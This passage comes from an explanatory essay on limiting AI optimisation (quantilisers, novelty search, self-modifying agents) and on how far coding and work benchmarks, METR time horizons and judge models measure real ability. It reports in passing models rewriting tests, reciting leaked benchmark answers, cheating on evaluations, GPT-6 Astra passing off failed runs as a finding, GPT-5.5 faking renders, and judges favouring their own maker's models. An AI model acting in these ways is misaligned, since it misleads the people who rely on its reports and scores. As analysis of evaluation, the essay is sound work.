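Even an agent that asks good questions will have an imperfect idea of the goal. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the resulting damage by limiting how strongly the agent optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

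Taylor's alternative, a quantiliser, starts with a baseline, which is a collection of ordinary actions and how often people take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so if *q* is 0.1, it picks from the best 10%. When *q* is 1, it imitates people, and as *q* approaches 0, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring baseline action.

The baseline limits how much harm the agent can do. Write *D*(*a*) for the probability of action *a* in the baseline and *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantiliser. Discarding everything outside the top fraction *q* makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm that the proxy leaves out, and is never negative, then

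Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times its ordinary level. Suppose officials reveal a secret in one of every 10,000 briefings they write. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 would reveal one in at most one of every 1,000, even if those briefings score highest on the proxy. An agent that maximised the same proxy might reveal a secret in every briefing.

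A quantiliser limits the change in behaviour for each action, which is a firmer guarantee than a penalty on KL divergence provides, because the penalty limits only the average change. Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar property, because picking the best of eight drafts can't make any draft more than eight times as likely.

A smaller *q* gives a higher proxy score but a weaker limit on harm. Suppose proxy scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ordinary behaviour causes an average harm of 0.1 on the same scale:

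| *q* | Average proxy score | Greatest expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10.0 | −7.33 |

Moderate selection gives the best guarantee in the table, which is consistent with the Goldilocks' law of Marklund and colleagues. But a developer can choose *q* this way only if they know how much harm ordinary behaviour causes, including kinds of harm that nobody has thought to measure.

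Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. In another, a car had to get out of a valley and reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In the third, a pinball game, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Agents that maximised the reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better.

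Plain imitation of the human players was harder to beat. The quantiliser did substantially better than imitation only in the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01. It did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The agents learned from recorded games and only approximated a true quantiliser, so the results are better evidence about the difficulty of building one than about the theorem. Carey also shows that if the proxy can understate an action's true value without limit, the guarantee disappears and only imitation has a guaranteed minimum.

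The main drawback of a quantiliser is weaker performance. It can choose only what people already do occasionally, so it is better suited to writing briefings than to making discoveries. If ordinary mathematical writing would produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis once in 10<sup>100</sup> attempts, an agent would need a *q* of about 10<sup>-100</sup> to find one reliably, and the limit on harm would then be useless. The limit also weakens over long tasks. An agent that picks from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps can make a harmful sequence 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times more likely. To keep the original limit, it has to choose among whole plans rather than step by step.

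The baseline must also be safe. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, which produces text like its training data. Such models are now easy to obtain, but plenty of the human writing they imitate is harmful. Actions that are safe when one person takes them may also be dangerous when many agents choose them at once. An ordinary share sale harms nobody, but a million agents that all pick from the same top 1% of trades might cause the crash in MIRI's example.

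### Searching for novelty

Quantilisers still optimise a proxy, but less strongly. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried removing the goal from the search completely. They wanted a controller that could get a simulated robot through a maze, and they searched for one with an evolutionary program, which makes altered copies of its more successful controllers and discards others. The usual approach favours controllers whose robots finish closest to the exit. Their hardest maze was deceptive because the robots that got closest in a straight line were in dead ends, and a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it.

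Novelty search instead favours robots that finish somewhere new. A robot's novelty is its average distance from the *k* most similar finishing points, among both current robots and an archive of earlier ones:

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μ*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *x* is where the robot finished and *μ*<sub>1</sub> to *μ*<sub>k</sub> are the nearest other finishing points. The first robot to enter a dead end scores well, but the hundredth scores almost nothing, so the search moves on to other parts of the maze. Novelty search solved the deceptive maze in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit solved it in 3 of 40.

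The result shows that pursuing a goal directly can be a poor way to reach it, but not that agents can do without measurement. Novelty is itself a number that the program tries to increase, and Lehman and Stanley had to decide that finishing position was the kind of novelty that mattered. The maze also had walls all round it. When they opened one side, robots could always find somewhere new by wandering further away, and novelty search rarely found the exit. A search for new kinds of briefing has no such boundary, and nearly all the new kinds would be useless.

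Edward Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tried to define what a worthwhile endless search would produce. They call a system open-ended, for a given observer, if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Outputs are novel if, whatever the observer has learned so far, later ones eventually become harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of the earlier outputs makes a later one easier to predict. A ticking clock isn't novel, and a screen of random dots isn't learnable because studying old dots doesn't help predict new ones. A good research programme meets both conditions, since its results keep surprising people who can still understand them after studying the earlier work.

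The definition doesn't require a system's output to be valuable, so a system could meet both conditions by inventing ever more intricate rules for a card game nobody wants to play. The definition also depends on an observer, which somebody has to choose.

### Why self-improving agents still need an evaluator

Recent self-improving systems combine this kind of exploration with an ordinary score. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) starts with one coding agent that edits its own program. It tests the edited versions on programming tasks and stores them in an archive, from which it picks versions to modify further. On the full benchmark, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that can also rewrite the part of the program that decides what to change.

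The archive serves much the same purpose as Lehman and Stanley's, because a version that scores modestly may lead to a better one later. In one task, agents had to write a reward that would teach a four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible. Jumping gets the body higher than standing tall, the more obvious solution. The new system almost always found rewards that produced jumping, while a version of the older system that people had customised for the task often got stuck at standing. When the researchers removed the archive and kept only the latest version, the median score on this task fell from 0.372 to 0.116.

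But these searches still have an objective. The system favors parents that score well and those with few working descendants. People chose the tasks, and the evaluation stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that a fully self-modifying system should in principle be able to change its evaluation too, and that their results don't yet establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

There are good reasons to prevent an agent from changing its evaluator. Most random changes to a working program break it, so a search that selected only for novelty would fill its archive with programs that fail in new ways. An agent that could edit its evaluation could also raise its score without improving, as the models that rewrote their tests did.

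An agent working on an ill-defined goal is limited by its evaluator. Zhang and colleagues included one task without an objective answer, in which agents read research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. The median test score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing AI reviewer, although the starting score was 0 only because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format. The researchers note that the task measures agreement with past decisions, not the quality of a review. An agent would lose marks for correctly recognising a good paper that the conference had rejected.

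## What a score on a checkable benchmark shows

The gap between matching a conference's decisions and being a good reviewer has a counterpart in other benchmarks. Suppose an agent passes 80 of the 100 tasks in a programming benchmark, and its developer concludes that it can do most of a programmer's job. The conclusion follows only if three things are true:

- The tasks are sound, so good work passes and bad work fails.
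- Passing takes the ability in question, and not just a memory of published answers.
- The tasks are a fair sample of what programmers do.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. It is hardly an issue in chess, because being good at chess means little more than winning games. It is more of an issue in programming, because a programmer's job includes a lot that no test suite checks.

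### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 repairs to open-source software. The agent gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its changes. Those tests come from the programmers who made the original repair. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

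In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting it. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. For example, one task's tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a solution had to use that name to pass. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task's description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

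These percentages apply only to the 138 hard tasks that OpenAI audited, but 59.4% of those is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. An agent that made every repair correctly but couldn't guess the tests' unstated requirements might therefore score no more than about 84%, and the best score was already close to that.

A model can beat this ceiling if it has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting named `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the software had added such a setting around version 4.1. To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, while a judge model checked their answers for details that the questions hadn't supplied. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced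 the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of one repair, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two groups then checked the flagged tasks separately. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the surrounding code several times before a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken, or 27% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers judged each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34%.

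The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with that score passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 remain without the 200 that the agents' review found broken, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken tasks. Some of these passes were probably undeserved, because the faults include tests too weak to reject incomplete repairs. (The earlier audit was likely to miss such tests, since it looked at tasks that a model tended to fail.) Other passes may have come from lucky guesses or from answers the model had seen. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

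### Code that passes and code that people accept

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review of the same code to find out how much even a sound test suite misses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original programmers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions closely and judged that none could be merged into the project without further work.

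Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. One of the four had a fault in its main function, three had poor documentation, and all four included too few tests of their own. METR estimated that fixing each one would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person had needed for a whole task.

Fifteen submissions from one model are a small sample, and METR's staff were not the people who decide what goes into these projects. METR (2026) therefore repeated the comparison with four active maintainers, who make those decisions. Without knowing whether a model or a human had made each repair, the maintainers reviewed 296 repairs by five models for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, along with 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years before.

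The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs. METR used this as the baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. They rejected some for style, but others for breaking another part of the program or not fixing the fault.

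METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't do acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually get to revise, and better instructions might have closed much of the gap. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2025. So the result is better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do today. METR also found signs that test scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates. This evidence is weak, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if we count only models that led the field when they came out.

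### How gradable tasks crowd out the rest

Human review is slow and must be repeated for every new model. Benchmarks that need it rarely become popular, as Wei noted, so few benchmarks cover work that a program can't check. METR gives the example of documentation, whose quality is hard to test automatically. A benchmark for the minister's briefing would probably check only its sums and dates.

Automatic scoring also shapes the tasks that a benchmark does include. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, note that it requires solutions in a set format, which leaves less room for different outcomes and for judgments about what is worth doing. In their own tasks, there are also no other agents, a single mistake is rarely penalized, and most settings change only when the agent acts.

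Developers make this problem worse by training their models extensively on tasks that a program can grade. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, points out that to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate ability at all, a benchmark builder must in effect design more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do.

The overestimate probably grows with the length of the work, because longer benchmark tasks resemble real work less. A ten-minute bug fix in a benchmark is much like one in an office. A month-long benchmark task has to be self-contained and end in something a program can score, but most month-long projects involve colleagues, and often somebody has to work out along the way what the result should be.

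Some evidence counts against the idea that progress is confined to tidy problems. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes or resources are limited. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on the tidier ones, but improved at a similar rate on both. However, every task had an automatic score, so the comparison provides no evidence about work that can't be scored automatically. Benchmarks could also make models look worse than they would on ordinary work, because benchmark builders tend to write tasks that current models fail.

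### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A score of 80% on one benchmark can't be compared with 80% on another, and a benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly every task. Kwa and colleagues proposed a more general measure called the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an agent completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long those tasks take humans.

They first had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program fits a curve to their successes and failures:

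*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task of length *t*, *h* is its time horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a horizon of 2 hours and a *β* of 1 has these chances:

| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
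| 24 hours | 8% |

This agent is 80% reliable only on tasks of half an hour or less, a quarter of its time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The 50% figure is an average, and an agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

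In the original data, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. People drew many conclusions from this trend that Kwa thought unjustified, and in January 2026 he published a list of the measure's limitations through METR. These are the main ones:

- A time horizon is not how long an agent can work alone. It describes the difficulty of the task, and agents usually finish much faster than people.
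- It is imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.
- It varies enormously between kinds of work. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes.
- It doesn't suit every set of tasks. In one collection of freelance programming jobs, models did no better on cheap jobs than on expensive ones, though price should be a fair guide to length.
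- The tasks are tidier than real work and need little background knowledge.
- The way METR calculates human times matters. Using the ordinary average would make tasks about 25% longer.
- A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can safely hand over two-hour jobs, since some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more.
- Nobody can measure horizons at 99% reliability without far better benchmarks. That would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, and if 2% of them were faulty, every model's horizon would come out as zero.
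- It is unclear what a horizon of several months would mean, because people do most work of that length together.

Background knowledge makes an especially large difference to how long a task takes. When Kwa and colleagues timed some real repairs to their own software, one took a maintainer 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes, so whether it counts as a short task or a fairly long one depends on who is timed.

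Kwa still stands by the long-run rate of growth, and a later reanalysis supports him. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, rising by 28–47% when the analysis counted failed human attempts, which METR leaves out.

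Individual models' horizons became harder to estimate as models improved, because too few tasks were hard enough. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of these take a person 8 hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the set could not establish the upper limit of its ability, and Understanding AI reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to affect the estimates more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its method, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and by June cheating had made it impossible to determine GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon. An update in November added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue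 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The missing unit of ability

An extra hour of time horizon, or even a doubling, need not represent the same gain in ability at every point on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 models and compared this with how long the task took people. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty climbed steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

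Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but one benchmark point doesn't represent a fixed difference in capability. A single new skill may raise a model's score from 10% to 30%, while the last few tasks may each require a different skill. Lewis accepts that a higher score usually indicates a better model, but he objects to claims about how much better it is or whether progress is speeding up.

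Suppose four successive models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Progress is accelerating if we measure it in hours, because the gains are 1, 2 and 4, but steady if we measure it in doublings, because each gain is one doubling. We can't tell from the results which description is right. Lewis found that METR's horizons rise roughly exponentially with the plain percentage of tasks passed, so a fairly straight line on a graph of the percentage becomes a steep curve on a graph of the horizon.

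Lewis also shows what taking hours literally as units of ability would imply. In METR's later figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes between two versions of one product would then be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, the steep curve may largely reflect how human completion times grow with difficulty.

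Head-to-head ratings, like those used in chess, come closer to having equal units, because a given rating lead always means the same odds of winning. But a model that wins 999 of 1,000 programming contests isn't a thousand times better at programming.

Lewis's argument refutes the claim that AI becomes twice as capable every seven months, but not the narrower claim that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles in that time, which is what METR measured. Task length also has a practical meaning that a percentage lacks, since employers pay for work by the hour. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad available, but he warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean a model can do a day's work.

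### What the scores are good for

Many decisions depend only on which model is better, and a faulty benchmark can still rank models correctly. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible, and three models can do 50%, 75% and 100% of the rest. They score 40, 60 and 80, so every score is too low but the order is correct. Leaked answers and cheating are more likely to change the order, because they raise some models' scores more than others. Models can also rank differently on tests than on quality. In METR's comparison with maintainers, GPT-5's code was substantially worse in style and maintainability than that of Anthropic's models, a difference that no test result would have shown.

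Benchmark tests are also easy to repeat. METR's evaluation of a new model involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day, although setting up the model and checking for cheating usually extend this to a week or two. The human completion times, which took more than 2,500 hours of work to collect for the original set, can be reused. Because every model is tested on the same tasks with the same scoring program, other researchers can rerun a public benchmark to check a surprising score.

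Human graders are an imperfect standard for correcting these scores. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human repairs their own projects had already accepted. Standards may have changed since, and the maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks. But they rated the average human repair as about 90% of the way to acceptable. Much of the disagreement was therefore over finishing touches, on which competent maintainers can easily differ.

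## How to evaluate work that has no answer key

Unlike a program, the minister's briefing has no tests to pass, so evidence of its quality has to come from people's reactions. Evaluators gather this evidence in four main ways. Experts can compare several versions without knowing who wrote them, graders can mark each version against a rubric, or a judge model can do the grading instead. Evaluators can also wait to see whether somebody accepts the work, pays for it, or has to repair it before using it.

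### Blind comparison by experts

In OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compare work by people and models. The benchmark contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own past work. Each task includes a request, any files needed, and a version completed by a professional. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled versions by people and models and explained their choices. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 has since drawn level with the professionals, according to *How close is AI to taking my job* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

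Testing one model with this method took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt. The resulting 1,980 comparisons took over an hour each on average.

The comparisons were also less blind than intended, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Appearance affected the results too. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers gave it a long prompt, mostly about checking the layout of its files, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. An expert is right to mark down a report full of black squares, but the gain probably came more from tidier files than from better analysis.

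Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts about the tasks GPT-5 had lost, the experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". A win doesn't show that the work is usable, since the professional's version might also have been poor.

GDPval's tasks are also less vague than most office work, because their prompts give the full context. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on these versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. A briefing is much easier to write for a fully specified request than for a minister who hasn't decided what to ask.

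### How far graders agree

Two experts who judged the same GDPval work agreed 71% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck. Suppose two graders each accept half of the work at random. They both accept a quarter of it and both reject another quarter, so they agree 50% of the time without having looked at anything. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts this chance agreement:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

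Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If the graders agree 70% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, *κ* is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

OpenAI also trained an automatic grader for GDPval. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If both verdicts were equally common and there were no ties, these figures would be 0.32 and 0.42 after correcting for chance, so the grader's agreement beyond chance would be about a quarter lower than the experts'.

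Two graders agree by chance much more often when one verdict dominates. If each accepts a random 2.5% of the work, they agree 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), so 95% agreement would be no better than chance.

Disagreement between experts limits what an evaluation can show. Suppose every pair of versions has a right verdict and each expert independently finds it with probability *a*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If that probability is 0.71, *a* is about 0.82. A flawless automatic grader would therefore agree with an expert only about 82% of the time, and a model whose work was better on every task would win only about 82% of its comparisons.

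Real experts' error rate varies from pair to pair, and is presumably lower when one version is plainly worse. If they erred 18% of the time on every pair, GPT-4o would have won 18% of its comparisons, but it won only 12.5%. Versions of similar quality are harder to judge, and they become more common as models approach the human standard.

Adding graders helps if their mistakes are random. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. But if two officials want different things from a briefing, there is no right verdict, and adding graders only shows more precisely how many people hold each view.

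### Grading against an employer's rubric

Unlike a comparison between versions, a rubric can include a pass mark to show whether the work is good enough. Chen and colleagues distinguish analytic rubrics, which score qualities such as accuracy and style separately, from atomic ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Graders should agree more easily when using an atomic rubric, but it can still leave out something important, as happened when developers used rubrics as rewards.

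Epoch AI based its pass mark on what it would require of its own staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its ordinary work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

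In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that graders judged AI models' work by the criteria Epoch would have applied to an employee doing the same task. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be content to automate the task. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it.

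One of the failures shows why such grading takes expertise. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who read only the write-up could have mistaken this for an interesting result.

Epoch tested six models again in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, although those two lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

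Epoch's results are good evidence that current models can't yet take over its work unsupervised. They are weaker evidence about other employers, who may have lower standards or different tasks. With 11 tasks, a single one can change the average a good deal. The average also leaves out some of the work that models already do well, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. An employer's standard can be stricter than what employees achieve. METR had its maintainers grade human repairs for this reason, and Epoch's tasks need the same check before anyone concludes that people would have passed.

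### Whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid a professional to do. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would find it at least as good.

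The best agent had a pass rate of 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, less than a year later. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12% to 21%, so the improvement is too large to be luck. Some of it came from a better setup, in which the newer agents could operate professional design software and a second agent criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others.

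In October 2025, the leading models matched or beat professionals in almost half of the GDPval comparisons but in hardly any of the Remote Labor Index projects. Both evaluations asked people to compare AI work with paid human work, so the grading method can't explain most of the gap, but the difference in tasks can. GDPval leans towards documents and spreadsheets with full instructions, while many of the Remote Labor Index projects need 3D models or video. Models won less often on GDPval tasks that took people longer, but their success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall with project length, so the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons from it. Readers therefore need to know which tasks a benchmark includes to make much sense of its percentages.

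Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index only imagine being the client. Real use gives firmer evidence because mistakes affect someone who relies on the work. For example, Epoch now partly automates its basic charts, which is a stronger endorsement than a high score. Another useful measure is the time needed to fix the work, which METR estimated for code that had passed its tests.

Reviewing AI work takes time as well, and Patwardhan and colleagues include this in a simple formula. Suppose a professional asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

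*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the review, *w* is the chance that the draft is good enough, and *H* is the time to do the task by hand. A typical GDPval task took 404 minutes by hand and 109 to review. GPT-5 needed about 4 minutes, and its win rate of 39% serves as the estimate of *w*, so the expected time is 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, a saving of about 11%. With GPT-4o and its 12.5% win rate, the professional would take about 464 minutes and do better without it. The formula leaves out the cost of a serious error that the reviewer misses, which in some jobs could wipe out the savings from hundreds of good drafts.

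Acceptance can also be a poor measure of quality. A client may accept mediocre work because it is cheap or the deadline has arrived, and a minister may approve a briefing without reading it. Real use rarely provides a fair comparison either, because people tend to give AI the jobs they expect it to do well.

### Judge models and their biases

A judge model can grade thousands of answers in the time an expert takes to compare two, and on simple material it can be quite accurate. RAND, a policy research organisation, tested five language models as graders on several sets of material. It found that giving a model a single rubric reduced its average error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than elaborate grading pipelines did. In several cases, the model was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders.

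Judges often favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) compared a GPT-4 model's ordinary answers with answers the same model gave when told to be brief or detailed. The judge preferred the brief answers to the ordinary ones 22.9% of the time, and the detailed answers 64.3% of the time. A statistical correction for length narrowed that range to 42–52%. Newer judges don't always favour length, and in 2026 they gave low marks to Mahmoud and colleagues' long medical answers.

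Some AI judges favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could often recognise their own writing, and that the better a model was at recognising its writing, the more it favoured it. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared judges with human experts and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both themselves and other models from the same company. An evaluator should therefore avoid using a judge from the same company as the model being tested, or use a panel of judges from several companies.

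The best recent figures on judges misled by polished work come from the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens the agent's files and the professional's, inspects both, and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it matched human evaluators on four earlier systems, then tried it on two newer models:

| Work judged | Human pass rate | Automatic judge's pass rate |
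|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated the newer models' success by a factor of 2.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is identical. It is therefore useful for comparing models but not for estimating how much paid work a model can do.

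A bathroom redesign project shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from the 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the geometry, but current agents are poor at operating such software. Each worker agent also kept revising its drafts until a second agent, acting as a critic, was satisfied. This may have added to the problem by favouring faults that AI reviewers overlook, though the Center for AI Safety doesn't test this explanation.

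### Making gradable tasks out of ordinary work

*Benchmarking Real Work*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, calls a task fuzzy if it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether anyone has reached it. Expert grading is expensive mostly because the experts have to understand the task first, so the proposal would use people who already understand it.

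Under the proposal, software engineers starting a job would first save a copy of the code and a rough description of what they want. After they finish, an AI system would turn the description and the result into a precise specification and a set of conditions for a judge model. The engineers could check these quickly, or grade an agent's attempt directly, because they would have just spent days on the problem.

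The idea is promising because it samples work that people do instead of tasks invented for a test. But a specification written afterwards contains things the engineer learned along the way, so the agent may get a clearer goal than the engineer had. If the agent gets only the rough description, the judge may penalise a sensible solution for differing from the engineer's. Abandoned projects, which may have had the vaguest goals, would also be missing.

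### When the work is beyond the grader

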